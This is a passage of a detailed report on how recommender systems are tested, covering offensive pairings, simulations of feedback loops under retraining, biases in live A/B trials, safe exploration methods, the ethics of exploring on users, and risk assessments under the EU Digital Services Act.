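The whole process cost $349 on one platform and $253 on the other, less than half a cent per session. Its output needs checking, since a model invented 904 session identifiers in an early run. The software now deletes any identifiers that do not appear in the input. On samples of about 200 sessions, a panel of three other language models agreed with the judge's verdicts 96% of the time on the family platform and 88% on the general one, but a human audit is still to come. Engineers tested two proposed fixes for the genre problem offline, and neither improved the ranking for the affected sessions.

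A model can detect an offensive pairing only from what the log contains. The log includes a cartoon viewer's profile and a horror film's rating, so a model can detect that mismatch even if the viewer never complains. It usually doesn't record a stillbirth, so the model may miss recommendations that are hurtful because of one.

### Offences nobody has listed

A tester can check only for offences that someone has thought of, and past cases support this objection. Reporters told Walmart about its films, and BuzzFeed and Channel 4 News exposed the problems at Google and Amazon. In 2006, after a dating advertisement ran beside a report of a rape and murder, the advertising network's spokesman told MediaPost, "You can't predict the news" (*Online Dating Ad Has Undesirable Match*). A tester doesn't need to foresee a particular murder to know that newspapers will report murders, so the excuse is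 generally weak. It is stronger for new slurs and for symbols that have a meaning only in one country.

Language models can widen the search for offensive pairings. A model trained on text about the racist comparison of Black people with apes can flag Walmart's pairing without a specific rule, and can propose thousands of similar combinations for people to judge. User reports widen the search further because they come from people who understand why a recommendation hurt. Each confirmed report can become a permanent test for later versions. But a report comes only after someone has seen the recommendation, and most people never send one.

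AURA also shows how easily a fixed list of categories can narrow a search again. When its models could name their own categories, they produced more than 30 overlapping ones on the general platform. Kim and colleagues then fixed a list of 13 and instructed the models not to invent others, which made the results much cleaner. But 42% of the bad sessions on that platform then fell outside any reported category. A new kind of offence would probably be among those sessions, so a team that wants tidy weekly reports could keep the fixed list and have a model or a person read a random sample of them.

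Testers can also estimate how many offensive pairings they have missed. If two teams search separately, one might find 40 pairings and the other 30, with 20 appearing on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's pairings, so it probably found about half of all of them, which puts the total near 60. Together the teams found 50, so about ten remain. This estimate assumes that the pairings one team misses are unrelated to those the other misses. Two language models trained on much the same text are likely to miss the same pairings, which would make the estimate too low. At least one of the teams should therefore be people, preferably from the groups that the recommendations are most likely to insult.

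## Simulations of repeated retraining

The behavioural tests in the last section examine a recommender at a single point in time. A feedback loop appears only after the system has learned from responses to its own choices, and a fixed log from an earlier system contains no such responses. Engineers can use last month's records to score a new recommender's first round of recommendations, but they have no responses to that round on which to train the second model.

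A fixed log also favours systems like the one that produced it. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) gives the example of MovieLens, a film site whose public ratings many researchers use to test recommender systems. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from the behaviour of many users, so other collaborative-filtering systems will probably do well on its data.

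### One round of a simulation

A simulation supplies the missing responses by inventing them. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, modelled an online shop, using the real purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. Their simulation works like this:

1. The researchers train a recommender on the first months of real purchases and set up a model of how shoppers choose without it.
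2. On each simulated day, the people who really bought something that day shop again, for the same number of items.
3. The recommender gives each shopper a list of 20 product categories. For each purchase, the shopper picks from this list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise the shopper picks from a personal set of options, of which 40% are popular with everyone, 40% are the shopper's own regular purchases and 20% are unfamiliar.
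4. The simulated purchases join the data, and at the end of each month the recommender trains again on the most recent ones.
5. After 24 months, the researchers measure how varied each person's purchases are, how unevenly sales fall across the catalogue, and how similar the shoppers have become.

A single simulation run combines the effects of several causes, so researchers repeat it with one part switched off or changed. If the recommender trains only once, any harm comes from the first model and its data, and the difference from the full run is the effect of retraining. If the adoption rate is zero, the run shows what the simulated users do on their own. Changing only the starting data shows how much that data affects the results. Few studies include all three controls.

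### Users who grow alike

In an early and influential experiment of this kind, Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items in every round. Each user weighed an item's appeal against its place in the list, so an item in tenth place needed about six times the appeal of one in first place to be chosen. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random list and an "ideal" list, which ranked items by their true value to the user.

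The researchers measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. Two people who have each read ten articles, with five in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. The researchers paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar, then took the pair's score and subtracted what it would have been with ideal lists.

When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike and then drifted back to the ideal level. When the recommenders retrained in every round, users under all four became more alike than their tastes justified, and they kept growing more alike without a matching gain in utility. The extra similarity therefore seems to come from retraining, but the comparison is imperfect because the retrained systems had only ten rounds of starting data, while those that trained once had fifty.

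Users who got less value from their choices had generally grown more like their partners. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes may lose the most, because a simple model represents them badly, and an average over all users would hide their loss.

Whether a starting skew grows may depend on its size. Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, simulated two equal groups of users, each preferring a different category of item. Their recommender suggested what the most similar users had chosen, and the suggestions that users accepted were added to the data. The runs differed only in their starting data. When each group had made 60% of its initial choices in its favourite category, that share stayed about the same over five rounds. Weaker preferences shrank and stronger ones grew. With a weak preference, a user's nearest neighbours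 come from both groups, which makes the recommendations more balanced between the categories. With a strong one, the recommender suggested items only from the favoured category.

### Interests that run away

In both experiments the users' tastes stay fixed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied the case where recommendations change those tastes, which Pagan and colleagues call the individual loop. Jiang and colleagues represent a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. Interest is degenerate if its distance from its starting point eventually exceeds any limit.

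In the simplest version, each time the system shows the item, interest changes by the rule

new μ = (1 + k) × μ + b

If k is above zero, interest compounds with each showing. With k = 0.01, b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, it reaches 2.7 after 100 showings and about 21,000 after 1,000. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k as the showings continue.

The general theorem allows for random changes in interest. It requires a level of interest above which every showing of an item has some chance of raising interest, and below which every showing has some chance of lowering it. If the system never stops showing the item, interest is then certain to pass any limit at some point, though it may come back. It moves away permanently if the size of each change is capped and, at extreme levels, the average change is outward by at least some fixed amount. The paper does not test whether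 people's real interests meet these conditions.

In the paper's simulation, a recommender chose five items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than Thompson sampling or an upper-confidence rule did. A random recommender was slowest, and all the others soon narrowed to five items. The recommender that knew the user's interests did not rely on biased logs or partial feedback, so correcting the data would not have helped.

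Exploration helped less than it did on the two-article site. A little random noise made the all-knowing recommender's effect worse, because it turned up items whose appeal grew even faster. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the effect. Adding new items worked better. Under Thompson sampling, interests stopped drifting to extremes when the pool grew in proportion to time, and slower growth was enough under the upper-confidence and random rules. The all-knowing recommender still drove interests to extremes. A news site gets new articles every hour, but Jiang and colleagues also let an "item" stand for a whole category, so a new murder report is not a new item if the reader's interest is in crime stories in general.

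### The diversity paradox

Several studies have found that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but make consumption across all users less varied, a pattern called the diversity paradox. This can happen if people who used to buy different things all start buying the same few bestsellers as well.

Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) found this pattern under most of the recommenders they tested. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across items and close to 1 when nearly all go to one item. As the adoption rate rose from zero to one, the average shopper's Gini coefficient fell by between 11% and 35%, so individual baskets became more even. Sales across the catalogue generally became more concentrated. One recommender, LightGCN, ended up suggesting only the 20 most popular categories, and shoppers became 110% more similar.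 Under NeuMF, the most accurate in offline tests, shoppers became up to 33% less similar, and total sales were about as concentrated as without it.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) added data from the music site Last.fm and followed the simulations month by month, whereas the 2025 study compared adoption rates only at the end of each run. Individual variety fell steadily at every adoption rate on both datasets. Heavier use of recommendations gave people more variety at the start but did not stop the decline, so the researchers call the individual gain illusory.

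The decline itself is weak evidence against recommenders, because simulated shoppers who never followed a recommendation (an adoption rate of zero) also narrowed their purchases. The assumed model of unaided choice therefore produces some of the effect.

The measure also has a flaw because it counts only the items a person has bought. Someone who buys only coffee, ten times, scores 0, which is perfect evenness, while someone who buys coffee nine times and tea once scores 0.4, which looks less varied. The 2026 study reports a related problem with the SpectralCF recommender. Last.fm listeners seemed to gain variety under it but had only spread their listening differently over artists they already knew.

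The evidence on concentration is stronger, because it comes from comparing simulated shops with and without a recommender. On the Amazon data, SpectralCF raised the Gini coefficient of total sales from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. When adoption rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item shown, rose by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. On Last.fm, where listeners' tastes overlap less, concentration changed little. Neither study includes a recommender that trains only once, so they cannot separate the effect of the initial data on concentration from the effect of retraining.

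### Restaurants in four American cities

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, did include that control. They simulated recommendations of places to eat in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago, using phone location data from October 2016 to March 2017. Unlike songs, restaurants require travel and can fill up, and each visitor changes the mix of people that other customers encounter.

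The researchers simulated 4,000 residents in each area (8,000 in Chicago), in equal numbers from four income groups. Residents kept their real daily schedules, and only the choice of venue changed. For each meal out, the recommender offered up to 20 venues within a realistic distance that still had room that week. It retrained every week on the previous four months of visits, for about three simulated years.

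They tested four ways of ranking venues. One used the resident's own past visits, and the others used similar venues, similar people, or the places where everyone tends to go next. They recorded two outcomes. The first was the share of venues that no simulated resident had visited in the last three months. The second was experienced segregation, which depends on the incomes of the people around a resident at those venues:

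segregation = ⅔ × the sum over the four income groups of |share of exposure − ¼|

A person who meets all four groups equally scores 0, and one who meets a single group scores 1. Shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% differ from 25% by a total of 0.4, so the score is ⅔ × 0.4, or about 0.27. The average score from Boston residents' real visits was 0.291. The table shows the simulated results for Boston, along with the offline accuracy score that platforms commonly use to choose a system.

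| Ranking based on | Offline accuracy | Segregation after retraining | Unvisited venues, trained once | Unvisited venues, retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| Similar venues | 0.308 | 0.283 | 5.1% | 21.0% |
| Similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 19.3% | 61.8% |
| Everyone's next stop | 0.066 | 0.182 | 12.0% | 47.1% |

With repeated retraining, 21% to 71% of venues across the four areas ended with no simulated visitors, compared with 5% to 30% when the recommender trained once. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the unvisited venues in every case. In Boston, choosing at random among the reachable venues left only 3% unvisited. The ranking by own past visits left 46% unvisited, of which about 3 percentage points would arise by chance, 12 come from the first model's ranking and 31 from retraining.

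The first model had learned from ordinary visits that its recommendations had not influenced, so most of this loss would have occurred without a biased log. But on the two-article site with the greedy learner, all of the loss comes from the log.

Venues disappear because the recommender ranks only those that appear in its recent data. A restaurant with no visits for four months drops out and cannot return, just as article B could not return without exploration. The loss was greatest in neighbourhoods that were already quiet, and somewhat greater in poorer ones. A restaurant's disappearance does not mean that it closes, since the simulation leaves out most of its real customers. The main runs assume that everyone follows a recommendation on every meal out. In Boston, fewer venues went unvisited when residents followed recommendations only part of the time.

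The most accurate ranking also left people 15% to 21% more segregated than they actually were. Retraining caused about three-quarters of that increase. People tend to return to familiar places, so a system scores well by predicting those returns, and it then keeps people around the same company. In Boston, the lowest of the four income groups was already the most segregated, and its segregation rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

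Retraining sometimes reduced segregation, as it did under the rankings based on similar people and on everyone's next stop. Those rankings mixed residents by sending them to the same venues, but left many other venues empty. The most accurate system in the 2025 shopping simulation made customers less alike, so accuracy does not always cause social harm.

### Promoting the less popular venues

Weng and colleagues then tried a correction that works on top of an existing recommender, called tail-boost. It gives each venue a new score:

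new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × unpopularity

The old score and unpopularity both run from 0 to 1, and unpopularity is highest for the venues with the fewest recent visitors. If λ is 0.35, the most popular venue nearby, with an old score of 1, gets a new score of 0.65. The least popular, with an old score of 0.5, gets 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.675 and moves ahead of it.

For each Boston recommender, they chose the strongest setting that cost no more than 15% of offline accuracy.

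| Ranking based on | Accuracy lost | Unvisited venues before | Unvisited venues after (approximate) | Change in segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past visits | 11.3% | 45.8% | 19% | −7.0% |
| Similar venues | 13.7% | 21.0% | 10% | −14.2% |
| Similar people | 13.5% | 61.8% | 15% | −3.6% |
| Everyone's next stop | 14.5% | 47.1% | 13% | +1.1% |

For three of the four, the correction offset most of what retraining had added, bringing the loss close to or below that of a recommender trained only once. These results come from one simulation per setting, in one city. A platform that ranks by own past visits could also switch to similar venues, which lowers accuracy by only about 4% and more than halves the unvisited share. An offline test would count against both changes, because it measures the lost accuracy but not the visits the changes would bring.

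Matching the correction to each person's history did much less. A method called xQuAD, which gives people about as many unpopular venues as they chose in the past, changed the unvisited share by between −8.7% and +0.9%. Most people's histories contained few unpopular venues, so their lists did too.

Occasional random recommendations are another remedy. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) simulated 4,000 users and 200 items, with a recommender that was retrained after each round. When it always recommended the item it predicted each user would like most, the same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in the next. Recommending a random item now and then made the outcomes more stable and the model more accurate. A company that simulates its recommender should compare each item's popularity across several runs, because the average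 over runs can be steady while the most popular items change.

### When popularity spreads good items

Concentration isn't always harmful. If people click more on better articles, popularity is evidence of quality, and a system that promotes popular articles will show good ones to readers who would not otherwise have found them.

Two theoretical studies work out when this happens. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017) models a market in which exploring takes mental effort. At intermediate levels of effort, choosing popular items helps the best ones rise, but outside that range it is more likely to hold them back. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) assumes that users can pick out the best item only within a random subset. It also finds that relying on popularity can be harmful or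 benign. If the ranking uses popularity wisely and users make a small effort to compare items, the popularity ranking comes to match the quality ranking exactly.

The shopping and restaurant simulations cannot show whether their loops spread good items, because they contain no measure of quality. In Barlacchi and colleagues' model, unaided shoppers choose by popularity, rarity and chance. Weng and colleagues' residents pick from the list in proportion to the recommender's scores, so they never stop going to a restaurant because it is bad, as some real customers would. Chaney and colleagues did give every item a true value for each user, and they found that users' choices grew more similar without a matching benefit. But their users already knew roughly 98% of an item's value before choosing, so recommendations could add little to what they knew.

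### How far to trust simulated users

A simulation is most credible when its result holds under different assumptions. Weng and colleagues varied venue capacity and the adoption rate in Boston, and the four recommenders ranked in the same order on segregation. The ranking also held when they repeated the test with parks and other recreation venues. By contrast, Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the model of user choice significantly altered the predicted diversity.

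*Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that researchers build their simulations so differently, and describe them so incompletely, that the results are hard to interpret, reproduce or apply elsewhere. Shared simulation tools should help. *T-RECS* (2021), for example, reimplements Chaney and colleagues' experiment with both single and repeated training. Stoecker and colleagues reviewed 24 studies that tested remedies and found that 54% measured only performance, such as click rates, and not whether the remedy made the system fairer.

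Few simulations can be compared with a live result, and the existing comparisons disagree. The 2025 shopping study matches a randomised experiment at an online retailer, in which collaborative filtering made each customer's purchases more varied but purchases across all customers less varied. However, Weng and colleagues point out that a randomised experiment on Spotify found the reverse.

Companies still have good reasons to simulate. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that developers can run many simulated experiments in parallel without exposing any users to them, but only a few live experiments at once. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) says that success in a simulation does not guarantee success with real users, but that simulations can catch many problems that would otherwise appear only after launch.

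A company with a few years of logs can check its simulator against its own past. Engineers would start the simulation from the data of two years ago, run it with the recommender and retraining schedule the company used, and compare the result with last year's log. If real sales became much more concentrated and simulated sales did not, the simulated users are wrong in a way that affects concentration. A good match would make the simulator more credible for small changes to the same recommender. It would be weaker evidence that the simulator works for a very different recommender, because several sets of assumptions about users could reproduce the same past and still lead to different predictions.

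## Live trials and the legal duty to assess risks before launch

A simulator that reproduces a company's past data can still mispredict how users will respond to a new recommender. To find out, the company has to show the recommender to some of them. Companies usually do this in stages, so that a bad system reaches few people.

### From shadow running to full release

The usual path has four stages:

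1. In shadow running, the new recommender gets real requests and makes its choices, but users go on seeing the old system's. Engineers can find crashes, slow replies and missing data, and can check the unseen choices for offensive pairings. They can't learn how anyone would have responded.
2. In a limited release, the new system serves perhaps 1% of users. Engineers watch for errors, complaints and sudden drops in clicks. They will notice large, quick failures, but too few people take part to reveal small or rare ones.
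3. In an A/B test, the old and new systems run side by side for long enough to compare them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in click rate from 5% to 5.1%, a site needs about 750,000 visits per group.
4. After full release, engineers can see effects that involve the whole site, such as a few popular articles crowding out the rest. By then they have no comparison group, unless the company keeps some users on the old system.

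Abensur, Lempel and colleagues (2019), in *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, call gradual release a tested method for models trained offline but counterproductive for contextual bandits, because a small share of traffic limits what they can learn. Their company, Outbrain, supplies recommendation panels to websites and chooses the panels' design with LinUCB, a contextual bandit algorithm. In one example, LinUCB took about two days to reach the point where it mostly chose the designs with the best estimated results. With 1% of the traffic, a similar algorithm would need about 200 days to collect as many responses, and an A/B test in its first weeks would mostly measure how it performs while still exploring.

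While a learner runs, Outbrain's engineers also test whether it makes similar choices for similar visitors and whether its choices change much from one hour to the next. These checks can reveal a learner that is reacting to noise. But a greedy learner on the two-article site would pass both, because it always shows article A to everyone.

### Why a small trial can misjudge a new system

Even a large, properly randomised A/B test can give the wrong answer. While the new model serves a small group, the old one still decides which items become popular and produces most of the data on which both models train. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, name the resulting error algorithm adaptation bias. They work at Roblox, and define the bias for a trial that gives the new system a share ρ of the traffic:

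bias(ρ) = effect measured in the trial − effect of full release

Each effect is the new system's average result minus the old system's, so the bias has two parts:

bias(ρ) = (new system's result in the trial − its result at full release) − (old system's result in the trial − its result when it serves everyone)

Suppose the old system gets 5.0 clicks per 100 visits whether it serves everyone or 95% of users. The new one would get 6.0 if it served everyone but gets 5.1 when it serves 5%. The trial then shows a gain of 0.1 clicks per 100 visits, while full release would bring a gain of 1.0, so the trial's estimate has a bias of −0.9. The company could easily miss such a small gain and drop the better system.

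Zheng and Zhao list several reasons a new system may do worse in a trial than at full release. An unfamiliar game may need thousands of players before it catches on, and a multiplayer game needs enough of them online at once. Game developers don't adapt to a ranking rule that affects few of their players, and the platform's payments to them may still reward what the old system favoured. The new model also trains mostly on users' responses to the old model's recommendations, so it gets little data on the items it would have promoted.

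Their evidence comes from two kinds of change at Roblox. The company introduced a new thumbnail format to different groups of users in two phases. Both times, the A/B test before launch found no significant effect, but the analysis afterwards found a gain, perhaps partly because creators had updated their pictures to suit the format. Changes to the ranking formula showed small gains before launch and consistently larger ones afterwards.

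The paper gives no figures for any of these gains and does not explain how the team measured them after launch, when there may have been no control group. A busy season could also raise the numbers. Chance is a less likely explanation for the ranking changes, because if a company launches the changes that tested well, some will have been lucky, and later gains should on average be smaller. But these cases were picked as examples of the bias, so they can't show how common it is.

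A long enough trial on 1% of users can reveal faults that develop within one person's history, such as a recommender narrowing a user's feed to sad videos because she watched a few. A fault that depends on the combined behavior of many users, such as restaurants dropping out of the data in the simulations of Boston, may not appear until most people use the system.

Zheng and Zhao propose three corrections:

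- Train each model only on data from its own test group, and give the groups equal traffic. This makes the comparison fairer, but they warn that it can be prohibitively expensive.
- Raise the new system's share in steps, including a stage at 50%, and compare the measured effects. If the gain is 0.1 at a 5% share and 0.5 at 50%, the team knows that the effect grows with scale, though not where it will end.
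- After launch, check which items gained displays, whether users stayed satisfied with them, and whether attention became more or less concentrated on popular items.

The 50% stage works against the purpose of a gradual release, since half of the users would get a system that might be harmful.

### Test groups that share their data

Sharing data between test groups can also make a poor new system look good. Suppose the two-article site tests the greedy learner against one that shows its less favoured article on 5% of requests, and both train on all the records. Both eventually learn from the second learner's exploration that B is better. The greedy learner then shows B every time and gets 8.0 clicks per 100 visits. The exploring learner still shows A on 5% of requests and gets 7.85, so the greedy learner wins the test. The greedy learner would have stayed with A and got 5.0 if it had run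 alone from the same log. If the site adopts it, the next article with misleadingly poor early data will stay off the page.

*A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) demonstrated this in a simulation with 11 items, whose click rates ran evenly from 5% to 15%. Five learners each made two million choices, and the results were averaged over 20 runs. When all five learned from the pooled records, the two greedy learners and an upper-confidence rule did far better than epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. When each learned only from its own records, Thompson sampling was clearly the best, and epsilon-greedy rose from last place to second. With pooled records, the greedy learners had benefited from the other learners' exploration.

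Even when the models stay fixed, the groups can influence each other if both models use features that the system updates from everyone's behaviour, such as a numerical summary of a user's tastes. Jeunen argues that pooling is widespread because one shared database is simple to run and modern models need all the data they can get. Companies also care more about improving a measure than about estimating exactly how much a change improved it. The simulation is much simpler than a real platform, and pooling matters less when the two models explore about equally.

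Abensur and colleagues at Outbrain call the problem "vicarious reinforcement". Their system labels every choice and response with the test and version that produced it, and each version learns only from its own records. Each version therefore learns more slowly, so this remedy suits tests with large groups better than a cautious first release.

### Safe exploration

A company can also limit the risk by controlling when a new policy may take over. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) starts from a trusted policy, usually the system already in use. The paper defines a learner as safe if its average reward is always at least as high as the trusted policy's would have been.

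The SEA algorithm keeps the trusted policy running and trains a new one on its records. After each record, it estimates both policies' rewards by off-policy evaluation and computes a margin of error for each. The new policy replaces the current one only when the bottom of its range is at least as high as the top of the current policy's range. The process then repeats, with the new policy collecting records and serving as the baseline.

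In the earlier example, the site that shows A on 90% of visits and B on 10% gets 5.3 clicks per 100 visits, while always showing B would get 8.0. With the paper's formula and a 5% chance of error in each range, the two ranges stop overlapping after roughly 20,000 visits. By then, the site has had about 540 fewer clicks than if it had always shown B.

Jagerman and colleagues proved that at any moment the chance of SEA deploying a worse policy is at most 10% with these settings. They saw no such deployment in their tests, which used three text-classification datasets and three web-search datasets with simulated clicks. The comparison with learners that explored freely depended on how noisy the clicks were:

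- With reliable or moderately noisy clicks on search results, SEA ended up about as good as the online learner.
- With nearly random clicks on the dataset with the fewest relevant documents, the online learner fell below the trusted ranking, and SEA did not.
- With nearly random clicks on the other two, SEA never deployed anything new, and the online learner overtook it.

A version of SEA that compares the two estimates without margins of error, as many companies do, also never fell below the trusted policy. On one classification task with accurate feedback, its gain over the trusted policy after a million rounds was 14% larger than SEA's. SEA's formal guarantee therefore reduced the gain on that task and prevented no failures in these tests, but six datasets are too few to rule out the rare failures it is meant to prevent.

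The guarantee also depends on sound records. In the search tests, the algorithm was given the true probability that a user would look at each position. The two-article site lacks this information, so SEA would estimate B at 2% and keep showing A. "Safe" means only that the new policy does no worse than the old one on the chosen measure. If the old system gets clicks by showing pram advertisements to bereaved parents, a new one that does the same counts as safe.

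### Adding new items over several deployments

New items are the hardest case for safe exploration, because the log has no records of them. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training from logs overrates new items and can produce a recommender much worse than the old one. They also tested a strict safety rule, which required the estimated lower limit of the new system's reward to exceed 95% of the old system's reward. The rule avoided this problem, but the resulting system almost never showed a new item.

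Their method, DEPSUE, applies the rule to the average over several deployments. For example, if the old system's reward is 100, the floor is 95. If the first deployment has a reward of 105, the second needs only 85 for the two to average 95. The method uses this surplus to show more new items, then trains again on the responses.

The test used a dataset of Wikipedia articles with 10,000 possible labels and treated 2,000 of them as new. Choosing a label for an article stood in for recommending an item to a user. The table gives averages over 30 runs, with rewards relative to the old system's.

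| Method | Reward, poor old system | New items shown | Reward, near-optimal old system | New items shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training from the log | 0.84 | 16.7% | 0.56 | 13.1% |
| Old system plus 5% random new items | 0.99 | 5.0% | 0.98 | 5.0% |
| DEPSUE, one deployment | 1.09 | 9.1% | 1.04 | 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, two deployments | 1.06 | 10.0% | 1.03 | 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, five deployments | 1.03 | 10.8% | 0.97 | 2.4% |

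Ordinary training broke the safety rule in every run. DEPSUE broke it in 2 of 30 runs with five deployments and a near-optimal old system, although the paper's text describes its record as perfect. Extra deployments brought in more new items but lowered reward somewhat. When the old system was already good, showing random new items 5% of the time introduced more of them than DEPSUE did, with a loss of about 2%.

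All the responses came from datasets, so nobody has yet shown that this works with real users. The averaging also means, though the rewards don't show it, that people who use the second deployment may get a service 15% worse than the old one because the people who used the first got a better one.

### Exploration as an experiment on people

Safety bounds can't settle whether that exchange is fair, which is an ethical question. In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues object that such systems experiment on people. A person designs an ordinary A/B test and decides when it ends, whereas in a contextual bandit, software decides which visitors get the uncertain option, and the experiment may never end. They argue that the particular risks of these autonomous experiments have received too little attention, although companies already run them on a massive scale.

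Their talk applied three principles from the ethics of research on human subjects: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimising the risk to them) and justice (spreading the risk fairly).

Respect for persons is the hardest principle for a recommender to satisfy, because readers don't know which article was picked at random and nobody asked for their consent. A company could let people opt out of exploration and show them only the articles it currently ranks highest. But it would learn less about those people, and if one group opted out more than others, that group would get worse recommendations.

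Whether a live trial distributes its burdens and benefits justly depends on the exploration rule. Epsilon-greedy spreads its random picks evenly over visitors. LinUCB's uncertainty margin is widest for visitors unlike those in its data, so people with unusual tastes or backgrounds take part in more of the experiments. They also stand to gain the most, since the model has the least data on what they want.

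Not exploring harms people too, though less visibly. Suppose the two-article site doesn't know whether B's true click rate is 2%, the rate in the log, or 8%. Showing B on 5% of requests loses 0.15 clicks per 100 requests if the true rate is 2%, and eventually gains 2.85 if it is 8%. Judged by clicks, exploring is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the true rate is 8%. On Facebook, the people harmed by a lack of exploration might be women who never see an advertisement for lumber work.

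This arithmetic is reasonable for news articles because a reader who gets a dull one loses a few seconds. It fails for a video about self-harm, because showing it at random even once could do serious damage that no number of extra clicks would make up for. The objection is strongest when a system explores its whole catalogue and much weaker when editors have approved every candidate, as at MSN, though even there readers could be told about the exploration.

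### What European law requires before launch

In the European Union, Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest platforms to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms. These include risks to human dignity, privacy, non-discrimination and children's rights. Platforms must do this at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

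The duty covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators that works with the European Commission. Article 35 requires these companies to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find. They must also publish their assessments, including those made before a launch, and have an independent organisation audit their compliance every year.

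The Act does not make clear which launches count. The European Commission's summary of the duty covers new functions likely to have "an impact" on the risks, without the word "critical", which would take in many more launches. Replacing one recommender with another could well qualify under either wording, but the daily learning of a system already in use probably does not. Verfassungsblog (2022) pointed out that human rights assessments are more commonly continuous, and that requiring assessments for new functions only partly makes up for a yearly schedule. A recommender that updates every 10 minutes, like Yandex Music's, has more than 52,000 versions in a year.

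In January 2026, the European Commission began investigating whether X, formerly Twitter, had met this duty by sending the Commission a risk assessment of Grok, an AI system, before adding Grok's functions to the service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, the Commission also extended an investigation of X's recommenders, opened in December 2023, to cover the one based on Grok.

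The Commission issued its first decision against a company under the risk-assessment rules on 28 May 2026. It found that the shopping site Temu had not diligently assessed the risk of illegal products on its platform.

The case closest to recommender testing is the Commission's preliminary finding, announced on 6 November 2026, that TikTok had inadequately assessed the "rabbit hole" effect of its For You feed (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The feed recommends more of what a user has watched, and the Commission is concerned about sequences of videos on sadness, isolation or body image. Checking videos one at a time can miss this harm, and an A/B test that measures viewing time may treat the longer viewing as a success. The Commission also preliminarily found TikTok's measures against the risk insufficient.

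TikTok can still contest the finding. It called an earlier finding, from February 2026, on features such as endless scrolling "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In the earlier case, the company could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

### What the published assessments leave out

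The published assessments contain little about how companies test recommenders. The European Board for Digital Services' review of the year to February 2026 draws on reports from 23 platforms and two search engines. The measures it lists for recommenders are mostly controls and design goals, such as letting users ask for less of a topic or ranking by something other than viewing time. Some, such as letting users reset their profile, were suggested by civil society groups rather than the companies. The testing that companies describe mostly concerns other systems, such as content moderation, though some search engines report using human raters to test their ranking. The Board doesn't judge whether any of these measures work.

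*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by ECNL, a civil society organisation in The Hague, is more critical. It reviews the risk assessments of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from 2023 to 2025. Each was more than 100 pages long, but none set out what level of risk was acceptable or which measures had determined its severity. TikTok, for instance, rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without showing how it reached that rating. ECNL found no information about any algorithms other than those for automated moderation, although the Act requires companies to consider how their recommenders and advertising systems affect the risks.

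Some of the numbers the companies gave had the same weakness as a recommender's log. X reported that users appealed about 2% of the posts it had labelled to limit their reach, and that it reversed 1% of those decisions. It took this as a sign of about 99% accuracy. But an appeal is voluntary, like a click on a "Not interested" button, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy for the 98% of labelled posts that nobody appealed. Having people check a random sample of labelled posts would give a fair estimate.

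The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* concluded that the first round of assessments and audits did not sufficiently cover platform design and was vague about data, measures and methods. Outsiders also lacked the data to check the companies' conclusions.

The European Board for Digital Services reports that some civil society groups have asked platforms to publish the results of A/B tests on features linked to systemic risks, including recommenders. This would be a large improvement, because the companies already have the results. But a statement that a new recommender caused no measurable harm in a trial would mean little unless readers also knew what share of users took part, how long the trial lasted, whether the groups shared training data, and what the company counted as harm. A two-week trial on 1% of users, with clicks as the only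 measure, could miss nearly every fault that the European rules are meant to prevent.
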